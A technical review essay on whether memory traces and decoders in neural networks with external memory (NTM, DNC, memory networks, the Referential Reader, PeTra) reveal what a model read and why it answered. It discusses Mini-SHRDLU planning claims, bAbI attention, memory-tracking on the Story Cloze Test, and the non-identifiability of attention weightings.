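With the constant values, Collier and Beel's NTM learned copy, repeat copy and associative recall about as fast as the original, based on the median of ten runs. They didn't examine the traces, so their results confirm that an NTM can learn those tasks, but not that other networks learn the same procedures. They also left out bit prediction and priority sort, the two tasks on which the 2014 traces had been most informative.

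Recent results with other kinds of recurrent memory show that performance can differ greatly between seeds. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained a recurrent model to keep a running total modulo 5. On sequences twice as long as in training, its accuracy over seven seeds averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. *SchemaMem* (2026) lists three runs of Gated DeltaNet on a task with eight addresses and eight possible values. All three reached their training target, but after a long delay they recalled 3%, 22% and 40% of the values they should have retained. Neither model has separate slots as an NTM does, so the figures don't apply to it directly. But they suggest that networks that look equally successful at the end of training may have learned different solutions.

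The published traces also come mainly from tasks with well-known algorithms. Researchers could recognise a copying loop or a tally because they already knew what to look for. When the procedure was less familiar, as with Castellini's multiplication network, they could learn little from the same kind of plot. Success on longer inputs helps rule out memorised answers, but Delétang and colleagues caution that without extracting and analysing the automata their networks implement, they can't strictly claim that the networks generalise to inputs of any length.

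A trace is more convincing when it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. The memory-size test checked such a prediction for the DNC in 2016. In 2019, Csordás and Schmidhuber saw in their traces that the temporal links were blurred, sharpened the links, and found that the retrained network started using them. But single case studies are still common. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) calls its memory for language models inherently interpretable and illustrates this with one retrieval task, finding the digits of a passkey hidden in a long text. The researchers knew in advance which tokens the model needed to find.

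## Does seeing where a model reads tell us what it read?

A trace lists the slots a model read, but finding out what those slots held usually takes a decoder. Researchers have to train the decoder on examples where they already know the answer, which limits what it can find.

### Decoding the Underground map

Graves and colleagues trained a decoder on the vectors that a DNC wrote while it received a map. The network received each connection's origin, destination and line as numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers collected 40,000 written vectors, paired each with the connection that arrived at the same step, and trained nine logistic-regression classifiers, one for each digit of the three numbers. Logistic regression scores each possible answer with a learned weighted sum of the vector's elements, so it finds only information that is encoded fairly simply.

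The same decoder read both the lookup key that lacked a destination and the memory slot that supplied the destination. A decoder trained on written vectors can work on keys because content lookup compares the two element by element, which pushes the network to use the same code for both. Decoding the key is especially useful because it shows what the controller was searching memory for.

The connections printed beside the slots in the published trace are the inputs that arrived when the network wrote most strongly to each slot, not decoder outputs. The plots of decoded vectors omit answers that were irrelevant to the episode, so a reader can't see whether the decoder favoured a station from another map.

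### Decoding a move before the network made it

Graves and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from a second decoder. They had trained a DNC by reinforcement learning on Mini-SHRDLU, a block puzzle inspired by SHRDLU, Winograd's classic program that moved blocks on instruction. An episode has four stages:

1. Up to six numbered blocks appear in a random arrangement on a 3-by-3 board, which the network can see throughout.
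2. The network receives up to ten goals. Each has a letter and up to six constraints, such as "block 6 is below block 2". One constraint arrives per step, and the network can't move any blocks yet.
3. A randomly chosen goal letter appears, with a signal to begin.
4. At each step, the network moves the top block of one column to another column or passes, which gives it seven possible actions.

In one published episode, the six constraints of goal T described two neighbouring stacks, with blocks 3, 5 and 4 from bottom to top on the left and blocks 6, 2 and 1 on the right. The network had written the constraints to a series of slots. When the letter T appeared, the read heads went to the slots that held goal T, and the network then solved the puzzle in the fewest possible moves. The researchers trained 20 DNCs and 20 LSTMs, and only DNCs completed the training programme.

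For the decoding test, the researchers ran 800 random episodes. In each, they found the slots that received more than 0.01 of a read head's weight when the goal letter appeared. They averaged the contents of those slots, taken from when the network had last written to them, into a single vector and trained logistic regression to predict the first five actions from that vector. They repeated this with 100 random splits, training on 80% of the episodes and testing on the rest.

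The decoder predicted the first action with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for guesses based on how often each action occurred. Up to about 60 steps could pass between the write and the move. Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had written its decision to memory before acting on it, and so had learned to make a plan.

This would take a lot of planning. When the network writes a goal, it doesn't yet know whether it will have to carry that goal out, so it would have to work out a first move for every goal it receives.

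### Could the goal itself predict the move?

The 17% baseline is low, since picking one of seven actions at random would be right about 14% of the time. A decoder could do much better by reading a stored goal, even if the memory held no plan. Suppose block 1 is on top of column 1, block 4 is on top of column 3, and the goal requires block 1 to be above block 4. The obvious first move is from column 1 to column 3. Because the network receives the board as input while it writes, it might store the positions of the two blocks along with the constraint. A decoder could then work out the move from this information before the network had chosen one.

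Even the constraints alone carry some information about the board, because the designers left out any that the starting arrangement already satisfied.

The obvious comparison is to train the same classifier directly on the constraints and the starting board. It might score well below 89%, since logistic regression is too simple to do much planning by itself, but a baseline of action frequencies doesn't show whether it would.

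A baseline that uses only the text and the model's observed choice can beat a decoder. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode the path that a language model had not chosen in a simple symbolic world. The decoder got 2.0% of test pairs right, while the baseline got 19.5%.

A decoder can also memorise the answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a decoder could only get right by recognising the word and memorising its label. On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a small neural network scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones. Logistic regression scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Because logistic regression was worse at memorising, its score on the real parts of speech is better evidence about the vectors, even though the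 two decoders did almost equally well on that task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, which favours pure memorisation.

Memorisation is less of a concern for Mini-SHRDLU, because Graves and colleagues used a simple decoder and tested it on new episodes.

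### Encoded information that the network doesn't use

Even if the slots contained the first move, the network might not have used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Decoders still recovered tense from the models' vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy on sentences of both tenses, compared with 80% to 83% for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In a separate test with random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, where guessing would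 give 50%.

A more direct test is to remove the information and measure the effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear decoder to find a property in BERT's representations, deleted the directions the decoder relied on, and repeated this until no linear decoder could find the property. They then measured how well BERT predicted words. Its accuracy was 94% before any deletion because the input included the words it had to predict. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

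| Property | Decoder accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

BERT encoded where phrases start, but at that point in the network it could predict words without this information. Removing part-of-speech information did hurt its predictions, although the control shows that much of the damage came from deleting so many directions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, decoder accuracy had almost no correlation with how important a property was for predicting words.

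*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) finds similar gaps within a single decoder for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. The researchers split the model's internal vector into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that influenced both the decoder and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of answers. Removing equally large groups that mainly influenced the decoder changed 6%, and removing random groups changed 1%. The difference between the first two kinds of group was smaller, at 12.2% versus 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

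A slot that a decoder can't read may still affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects and then swapped internal vectors between images. In the middle layers, swapping the vector for an object could change the count, even though decoders found little information about the count there. In the final layers, decoders recovered the count from such vectors with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them had no effect.

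### What would settle the block puzzle

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a decoder could predict the future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model has no need to plan. They call something a plan only if it causes the later output and shapes the steps that lead up to it.

The closest recent parallel to Mini-SHRDLU is *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which gave language models the first line of a couplet. In the largest model of each of three families, a decoder could predict the word that would end the second line from the model's internal vector at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced this vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines took the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because those models still relied on the last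 word of the first line. The decoder results alone would have suggested that all three models planned the rhyme.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller set of tests on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has no external memory, but its hidden state has a vector for each square of the board. From these vectors, decoders predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto each square or push a box off it, and did so much better than decoders that saw only the board. The decoded plan became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

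The researchers then edited the plan in levels they had built with a short and a long route, using the decoder's vectors to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent down the long one. With edits to the final layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. It pushed a box along the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% with random vectors. This is good evidence that the agent used what the decoders found. It is weaker evidence of planning far ahead, since *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that most of these levels don't require it.

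For Mini-SHRDLU, a researcher could run two episodes with the same goals but different starting boards, chosen so that the best first moves differ. After the network has written the goals to memory in both, the researcher would copy the first episode's memory into the second and give the signal to begin. Both memories contain the same goals, so if the network makes the first episode's move, something else in the copied memory must have caused it. If it makes the right move for the board it sees, it probably didn't rely on a stored decision.

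Neither result would be fully conclusive. The copied memory might hold the old board rather than a finished decision, and the controller could keep a plan in its own hidden state. Researchers would also need to check that the swap can change behaviour at all, for example by copying in a memory with different goals. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an intervention that failed such a check. It changed none of 400 answers at a point where it should have, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion either way.

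### Codes without labels

Csordás and Schmidhuber found it "difficult to prove" that the original DNC used a different key for each repetition in their copying task, because they couldn't easily interpret its keys or the vectors it wrote to memory.

In the Underground task, the network stored something it had just received, so the input provided the label. In the copying task, the important part was a tag that the network generated for its own use, so no input provided a label for it. A decoder trained to recover the copied data could work perfectly without revealing that the tag exists.

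Once researchers have a guess, they can make labels from it. Here they could label each written vector with the number of its sequence and train a decoder to recover that number. Success would show that the vectors distinguish the sequences, but the researchers would still have to test whether the lookups depend on that distinction. The labels in Wang and colleagues' 2019 cluster plots also had to come from a guess.

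### When one slot holds several inputs

A decoder that names one record per slot assumes that the slot holds one record. But writes can leak into other slots, and old contents can survive an incomplete erasure. Suppose a slot receives record A with a write weight of 0.9, followed by leaks from records B and C with a weight of 0.1 each. If every erase vector is all ones, the slot ends up holding the sum of the three written vectors, each multiplied by

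c(t) = w(t) × (product of 1 − w(s) over all later writes s),

where w(t) is the weight on this slot at write t.

| Record | Write weight | Share left with full erasure | Share left with no erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After ten such leaks with full erasure, A's share falls to 0.31 and the leaks total 0.65. A decoder might still output "A", because no single leak is larger than 0.1, but most of what a head reads from the slot would come from other records.

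More even mixtures can be ambiguous. Suppose the code stores origins and destinations in separate parts of the vector, and a slot holds equal amounts of "Victoria to Green Park" and "Charing Cross to Piccadilly Circus". Their sum is the same as the sum of "Victoria to Piccadilly Circus" and "Charing Cross to Green Park", so no decoder could recover the correct pairs from this slot. The decoder for the Underground map might even output a station that was in neither pair, because it recovers each digit separately and could combine digits from two station numbers into a third.

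The researchers made the Mini-SHRDLU decoder's input by mixing every slot above the 0.01 threshold with equal weight. A slot that a head barely read therefore counted as much as one it read almost exclusively, so the 89% result doesn't show whether any single slot contained the first move.

Researchers who record the add and erase vectors as well as the weightings can calculate exactly how much of each write survives in a slot, even if they can't interpret the stored vectors. But a single write can combine several inputs, as the NTM's item summaries in the associative recall task seem to do. The network wrote each summary when a delimiter arrived, so labelling the slot by the input at that moment would give "delimiter", even if the slot held nothing from other writes.

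## Do the slots a model reads match the evidence for its answer?

In some models, an observer can tell what a slot holds without a decoder. The memory networks that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on bAbI, for example, store one sentence of a story in each slot. Researchers can therefore compare the sentences a network weights most heavily with the evidence for its answer.

Researchers can test whether the slots a model reads match the evidence for its answer in two ways. In a test of agreement, they compare the slots with the evidence a person would cite. In a test of sufficiency, they give the model only the material it read most and check whether its answer stays the same. The two tests can give different results because a network might read the sentences a person would cite but answer from its hidden state, or it might depend on a sentence that no person would call evidence.

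### Attention over story sentences

bAbI marks the supporting facts for every question, which are the sentences a person needs to work out the answer. In one story, Sam picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple. The last two sentences are enough to say where the apple is.

Memory networks answer questions that depend on several facts with several lookups, called hops, and add the result of each hop to the query for the next. On questions with two supporting facts, Sukhbaatar and colleagues' network got 62.0% wrong with one hop and 15.6% wrong with two. The network probably uses the second hop to fetch the second fact, but error rates can't show which sentences it read.

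*Structured Attention Networks* (2017) trained this kind of network on 1,000 examples of each question type and measured how accurately it answered questions and chose facts.

| Supporting facts per question | Right answer | Right facts selected |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 87.3% | 46.8% |
| Three | 52.6% | 1.4% |

If both columns are shares of the same questions, the network selected the wrong facts but still answered correctly on at least 40.5% of the two-fact questions (87.3 − 46.8). For three-fact questions the minimum is 51.2%, nearly all of its right answers.

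The scoring may exaggerate the mismatch because it treats the network as choosing one fact per hop. A network that divides its weight between two relevant sentences in the same hop could be marked wrong. Even under this scoring, another model in the comparison with almost the same answer accuracy on two-fact questions, 84.7%, selected the right facts 81.8% of the time, so answer accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model selects the right facts.

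The model in *Attentive Memory Networks* (2017) solved 18 of the 20 bAbI question types but also failed on three-fact questions. Its attention was much more spread out on these questions than on the others. This may have caused the errors, but the stories for these questions are also the longest in bAbI, sometimes over 100 sentences, and softmax attention tends to spread out more as the number of slots grows.

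Published examples usually look better than these averages. *Working Memory Networks* (Pavez, Allende and Allende-Cid, 2018) includes a table of attention weights for a story where the question is what colour Greg is. The network runs eight lookups in parallel at each hop, and the table shows the sum of the eight weights on each sentence.

| Sentence | Supporting fact | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
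|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian is white | No | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Bernhard is white | No | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Julius is a frog | Yes | 0.16 | 2.03 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Julius is white | Yes | 0.09 | 0.23 | 2.42 | 1.32 |
| Greg is a frog | Yes | 1.95 | 1.60 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The largest weight moves from Greg the frog to Julius the frog and then to Julius's colour, as a person would reason. Pavez and colleagues consider this a nice feature of memory networks, though researchers dispute how far attention weights explain an output. The example is also weaker than it looks because every colour in the table is white, so the network could have found the answer in any of the three colour sentences. The weights of eight lookups should add up to 8 at each hop, but those in the table add up to only 2.73 at hop 1 and never more than 4.35. Between 46% and 66% of the weight at each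 hop must therefore lie on slots that the table leaves out.

### Evidence divided between two slots

In *MEMO*, Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020) built a memory network for a task from neuroscience in which no single slot holds the answer. The memory stores pairs of images, with A and B in one slot and B and C in another. Given A, the network has to choose between C, which is linked to A only through B, and a lure from another chain of pairs in the same memory. The researchers know which two of the 32 slots hold the evidence.

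The MEMO model made the right choice 98.3% of the time, compared with 96.9% for a DNC and 61.0% for the memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues. With chains of four images, only MEMO could still link the first to the last. It got 97.2% of those questions right, while the DNC scored close to chance.

Banino and colleagues plotted the weights for one question. At the first hop, MEMO read the slot that paired A with B. At the second, most of the weight was on the slot that paired B with C, but some stayed on the earlier slot and a little fell on the slot with the lure. The third hop confirmed the choice. The researchers considered all of this weight appropriate, including the weight on the lure. That is reasonable, since the network has to rule the lure out, but if weight on the wrong answer counts as reading the evidence, few patterns would count as a mismatch. The paper also gives the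 number of the B–C slot as 25 in one sentence and 16 in another, which makes the match harder to check.

Another trained copy of MEMO reached the same accuracy with seven hops. The first two read the A–B slot and the next three read the B–C slot, each with nearly all the weight on one slot. Both copies read the evidence a person would cite but handled it differently, so a match between slots and evidence doesn't show how a network combines the facts it reads.

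MEMO's weightings also affect the answer by influencing when the model stops reading, an effect that the read vectors don't show. A separate part of the network compares each hop's weighting with the previous one to decide whether to stop, because reading the same slots again would retrieve nothing new.

### Memories that keep track of people

Agreement is harder to achieve on ordinary text. GAP is a set of short Wikipedia passages, each with a pronoun and two names. People have labelled which name, if either, the pronoun refers to. Researchers score models by F1 (maximum 100), which combines the share of predicted links that are right with the share of true links that the model finds.

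Liu, Zettlemoyer and Eisenstein (2019), in *The Referential Reader*, trained a model that reads a passage one word at a time. At each word it can overwrite a slot with a new person, update the slot of a person it already tracks, or ignore the word. It can also do each of these partially. The model calculates the probability that two words refer to the same person directly from these operations:

P = Σ (o₁ + u₁) × u₂ × K

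The sum runs over the slots. For each slot, o₁ and u₁ are the overwrite and update weights at the earlier word, u₂ is the update weight at the later word, and K is the fraction of the slot that survives any overwriting after the earlier word. Suppose the model writes "Julie" to a slot with weight 0.9 and updates the same slot at "she" with weight 0.8. If nothing overwrites the slot in between, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An overwrite weight of 0.5 between the two words would halve it to 0.36.

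The answer therefore depends entirely on the recorded operations, but this doesn't guarantee that right answers come from sensible slots. With two slots, the model reached an F1 of 72.1, or 78.8 with word vectors from BERT. In the example that Liu and colleagues plotted, it ignored the name Cathy Vespers and filled a slot with the adverb "coincidentally". At the final "she", it divided its weight between overwriting the right person's slot, updating that slot, and, weakly, updating the slot that held the adverb. The researchers note that the model could still get credit for the right link if the partial update was above the threshold for predicting a link.

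In *PeTra*, Toshniwal, Ettinger and colleagues (2020) built a simpler model with the same three options and tested whether its slots tracked people. They first labelled 100 passages with the number of people mentioned. Each strong overwrite should mark a new person, so the number of strong overwrites should match the label. They chose the cut-off for "strong" that worked best on those same passages, so the results are a best case. In another test, ten annotators compared plots of the two models' memory operations. They were told to look for every mention of a person, with one slot per person and one person per slot.

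| | Referential Reader | PeTra |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on pronouns | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| Correlation between F1 and accuracy in counting people | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Share of judgements that preferred its memory operations | 8% | 74% |

In the other 18% of judgements, annotators had no preference. Two people judged each of the 50 passages, and they gave the same verdict on 68% of them and preferred opposite models on only 8%. Although the models' F1 scores differed by less than three points, their slots differed greatly in how well they matched the annotators' idea of tracking.

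PeTra's slots could also be wrong when its answer was right. In one passage, it correctly linked "she" to Julie but failed to connect three mentions of Bethenny and missed Jason altogether. The Referential Reader correctly linked "She" to a runner called Neef but tracked her in four of its eight slots. In another passage, it tracked Robert Fripp in six slots and Steve Ball in three, so at least one slot must have tracked both men.

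The training data partly explains these errors. GAP labels only the links between a pronoun and two names, so the model isn't trained to connect one mention of Bethenny with the next. Toshniwal and colleagues had to add a penalty for treating too many words as people. Without it, the model tended to treat every word as part of a person's name, yet it still resolved pronouns well.

Under this formula, a model can link two words correctly even if it divides its memory badly. If it spreads its weight evenly over four slots at both words, the probability of a link is only 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. But researchers use validation data to choose the threshold for predicting a link, and if the threshold is low enough, 0.25 still counts as a link.

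### Tracing reads back to the story

La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020), in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, tested sufficiency. They wanted to trace each slot that a DNC read back to the input that had filled it, which is difficult if one slot holds several inputs. They therefore removed the parts of the DNC that cause this:

- **Content-based writing.** In a story with several facts about the same person, a content lookup could send them all to the same slot.
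- **Overwriting.** Each write goes to an unused slot, and the network has no way to free a slot again.
- **Temporal links.** These slowed training considerably and lowered performance, probably because related information was far apart in the long inputs.

This leaves only the write gate and the weighting over unused slots: w = g_w a. A full memory would still force the network to reuse slots, so the researchers provided plenty of them (512 for the stories). They also randomly dropped some of the controller's direct output during training to encourage the network to use its memory. *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) adds that the researchers stopped feeding read vectors back into the controller.

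They used the network on the Story Cloze Test, which presents a four-sentence story and two possible endings. The network has to choose the right ending. The researchers call the four sentences premises and rank them as follows:

1. While the network reads the story, record which slots each word writes to with above-average weight.
2. While it reads the ending that it chose, record the ten slots with the highest read weights at every word.
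3. Trace these slots back to the words that filled them, and count the reads for each premise.
4. Rank the premises by their number of reads.

In a blog post about the method, La Rosa (2020) gives an example with one recorded read per step. Eight words fill slots 1 to 8, and the network then reads slots 2, 3, 5, 1, 5 and 7.

| Premise | Slots filled by its words | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
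| 2 | 4, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 1 |

Premise 1 ranks first, but it also has the most words. The count isn't adjusted for length, so a longer premise has more chances to be counted. The count also doesn't reflect how strongly the model read each of the top ten slots.

The method ranks whole premises because what the network writes at each word also reflects the words before it. La Rosa reports in his 2024 thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, that scores for individual words can be misleading, and that the highest score sometimes goes to the full stop at the end of a sentence.

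### A maze with known evidence

La Rosa and colleagues tried the method on a task where they knew the right evidence before applying it to stories. An agent moves along a corridor of 25 steps and must turn north or south at the end. Each step displays a symbol for one of the two directions, but only one step's symbol matters, and the starting position indicates which one.

The test was whether the slot from the relevant step was among the two most-read slots when the agent reached the junction. It allowed two slots because the agent might also need the information from the start. The relevant slot was among the two at least 60% of the time, even in the worst training runs. Two steps picked at random would include the right one only 8% of the time. The match improved during training as the agent's reward rose.

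This is good evidence of agreement, and better than most of the bAbI results. It doesn't show that the two slots were sufficient, because the researchers didn't test the agent with only those slots. They suggest that results varied between runs partly because the network sometimes didn't use its memory and relied on the controller instead.

### Is the most-read premise enough?

On the Story Cloze Test, the simplified DNC chose the right ending 72.1% of the time, the same as an earlier LSTM model. Setting the controller's direct output to zero lowered accuracy only to 68.8%. The memory can therefore support most of the network's performance, though the controller's hidden state still carries over from the story to the endings.

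La Rosa and colleagues tested sufficiency by replacing the full story with a single premise and checking whether the network still chose the same ending, correct or not. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Premise given to the network | Training stories | Development stories | Test stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-read | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Least-read | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |

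The order is the same in all three sets, so the ranking contains some information about what drives the choice, but the effect is small. Given only its most-read premise, the network repeated its original choice in 63.8% of the test stories and chose the other ending in 36.2%. Choosing at random between the two endings would repeat the original choice half the time. If a premise settles the choice in some stories and the network chooses at random in the rest, the most-read premise settles about 28% of stories, compared with 11% for a random premise.

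Some of those changes may come from the unusual input. The network had trained on four-sentence stories, so a one-sentence story could disrupt its predictions even if that sentence held all the evidence. Giving it the two endings with no story would be a useful comparison, but the researchers don't report doing this.

### How many reads to count

The ranking depends on how many slots the method records at each word. La Rosa and colleagues compared several settings on the development stories.

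| Slots recorded at each word | Most-read premise repeats the choice | Least-read premise repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| 25 | 71.1% | 40.0% |
| All above the median | 40.0% | 48.9% |

When one slot is recorded per word, the reads usually cover only one or two premises and the others tie at zero, so the choice of a least-read premise is almost random. Recording 25 slots identifies the least useful premise better but the most useful one slightly worse. Recording every slot above the median reverses the ranking, and the "most-read" premise does worse than a coin toss. The researchers recommend choosing the number of slots according to what the user wants to know, so the same trace can support different explanations.

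Small differences in this table probably mean little. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/45, as if each came from only 45 comparisons, although the paper describes them as averages over ten runs. If each did come from 45 comparisons, the results of 75.6% and 73.3% differ by only one story.

### Two randomisation checks

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. To check this, La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to an untrained network with random weights and trained another network on stories with shuffled labels.

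| Network | Right endings | Most-read premise repeats the choice | Least-read premise repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 58.6% | 51.8% | 62.8% |

In the untrained network, the ranking made almost no difference, as expected. That network still repeated its choice about 56% of the time, which is a more realistic baseline than a coin toss. The trained network's 63.8% is only about eight points higher.

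In the network trained on shuffled labels, the least-read premise was much better at reproducing the network's choice than the most-read one. The researchers suggest that the altered labels taught the network to pick the ending that least resembled what it had read. This result confirms that the ranking depends on training, but it also means that the most-read premise isn't always the one behind the answer. Someone who saw only the trace couldn't tell that the ranking was reversed.

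### The comparison with LIME

LIME is a general method that estimates how much each word in an input matters by making many small changes to the input and measuring their effect on the output. La Rosa and colleagues ran it on the same network, where it took an average of 15 minutes per story, compared with a few seconds for their own method. LIME assigned most of the importance to words in the two endings and almost none to the premises.

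The researchers regard LIME's emphasis on the endings as a shortcoming, because they wanted to know which premise led to the choice. But the wording of the endings may have mattered more than the premises. Memory tracking couldn't have revealed this, since it ranked only the premises in this experiment. The researchers also didn't run the sufficiency test on premises chosen by LIME's scores. The comparison therefore shows that memory tracking is faster and identifies a premise more directly, but not that it is more faithful.

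### Are the premises "prime implicants"?

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the premises their method finds are prime implicants. In logic, a prime implicant is a set of facts, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees a conclusion whatever the other facts are. The results don't support this conclusion. In more than a third of stories, the premise found does not reproduce the choice, so it doesn't guarantee it. In the other stories, the researchers only showed that the choice stays the same when the other premises are removed. They would also have to show that it stays the same when those premises are changed.

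### The missing removal test

La Rosa and colleagues also state in the abstract of their 2020 paper that removing these sentences changes the network's prediction. This differs from claiming that the sentences are sufficient for the prediction. If two premises each support the same ending, either could be enough by itself, and removing one would not change the prediction.

The paper reports no results for such a test. In its closest experiment, giving the network only the least-read premise changed the choice in 46.4% of test stories. But this removes three premises at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the most-read one. A direct test would remove only the most-read premise from each story, count how often the choice changes, and compare this with removing a random premise.

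The 2021 discussion paper drops the claim about removal and works through one story, in which a woman meets a boy through an online game. The network chose the ending in which they become a loving couple. The researchers then rewrote individual premises, for example replacing "They finally met in person and hit it off" with "They never met in person."

| Premise rewritten | Its share of reads | Confidence in the original ending |
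|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.95% |
| 2 | 21% | 88.95% |
| 3 | 36% | 77.68% |
| 4 | 39% | 60.65% |
| 3 and 4 | 75% | 36.98% |

The premises with more reads had larger effects, but not in proportion. Premise 2 received a fifth of the reads and had no effect. Premises 3 and 4 received almost equal shares, but rewriting premise 4 reduced confidence by 28 points and rewriting premise 3 reduced it by only 11. Contradicting a premise is a stronger intervention than removing it, yet in this story contradicting the most-read premise didn't change the prediction. The prediction changed only when the researchers rewrote both premises 3 and 4.

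La Rosa's thesis repeats the 2020 results under the name "fidelity" and doesn't add a removal test for this method. It generalises the scoring formula so that a user can rank single words or longer passages and count reads over one step or many. It also reports that the simplified DNC takes more than twice as long to train as the controller alone. It suggests using gradients to check how much each element of the read vectors contributed, in order to detect answers that bypass the memory.

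## Why can a memory trace mislead about what caused an answer?

A trace records weightings, but a weighting affects the answer mostly through the vector that the head reads. Different weightings can produce the same vector, and the answer may not depend on that vector at all.

### Different weightings can return the same vector

Suppose a memory has four slots, each holding two numbers, and two weightings that have no slot in common.

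| | Contents | Weighting A | Weighting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slot 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slot 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slot 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

Reading slots 1 and 2 with weighting A returns (0.5, 0.5), and so does reading slots 3 and 4 with a second weighting. A trace of weighting A would identify slots 1 and 2, but the rest of the network would have received the same vector from slots 3 and 4.

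In general, let d(i) be the difference between two weightings at slot i. They return the same read vector if

Σ d(i) M(i) = 0.

This is one equation for each of the W elements in a slot. If both weightings add up to one, the differences must also add up to zero, giving W + 1 equations for N slots. The solutions form a space of dimension at least N − W − 1. In the example this is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, because the only possible change is to move equal amounts of weight between slots 1 and 2 on one side and slots 3 and 4 on the other. For the NTM's memory of 128 slots with 20 elements each, the minimum is 107.

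*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) makes the same argument about attention. It separates the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and finds that most of the attention to separator tokens (markers between passages of text) is in this part. The numbers left after subtracting it no longer form a weighting. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) tries to fix this problem with a different calculation.

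The problem is smaller than the figure of 107 suggests, because many of the alternatives aren't possible weightings. Weights can't be negative, so weight can move away only from slots that have some. If a head is entirely on slot 3 in the example, it reads (1, 1), and no mixture of the other slots gives that vector. A weighting that is entirely on one slot is unique whenever that slot's contents are not a weighted average of the other slots' contents. This is true of every slot if they all hold different vectors of the same length, since averaging such vectors gives a shorter one. It is not true of slots that hold the same vector as another slot, as empty slots often do.

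*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the model must be able to produce the alternative weights. This condition is very restrictive for content lookup. If all the slots hold vectors of the same length, two lookups with different weightings can never return the same vector. (If each key is scaled to length 1 and multiplied by its key strength, the difference between the two resulting vectors has a positive dot product with the difference between the two reads whenever the weightings differ.) This guarantee does not hold if the slots differ in length, the memory stores values separately from keys, or the head can also use shifts or links.

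Two weightings that return the same vector can still have different effects later. If an NTM head moves forward one slot without a new lookup, it next reads (0.5, 1) if it started with weighting A, but (0.5, 0) if it started with weighting B. In a DNC, the read weighting also affects which slots the free gates release and where the temporal links lead. A transformer calculates new attention weights for each token, so the weights affect later computation only through the vector they return.

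### A large weight can contribute little

Slot i adds w(i)M(i) to the read vector, so the size of its contribution depends on the norm of its stored vector M(i) as well as on its weight w(i). A weight of 0.9 on a vector of norm 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of norm 1 contributes 0.1.

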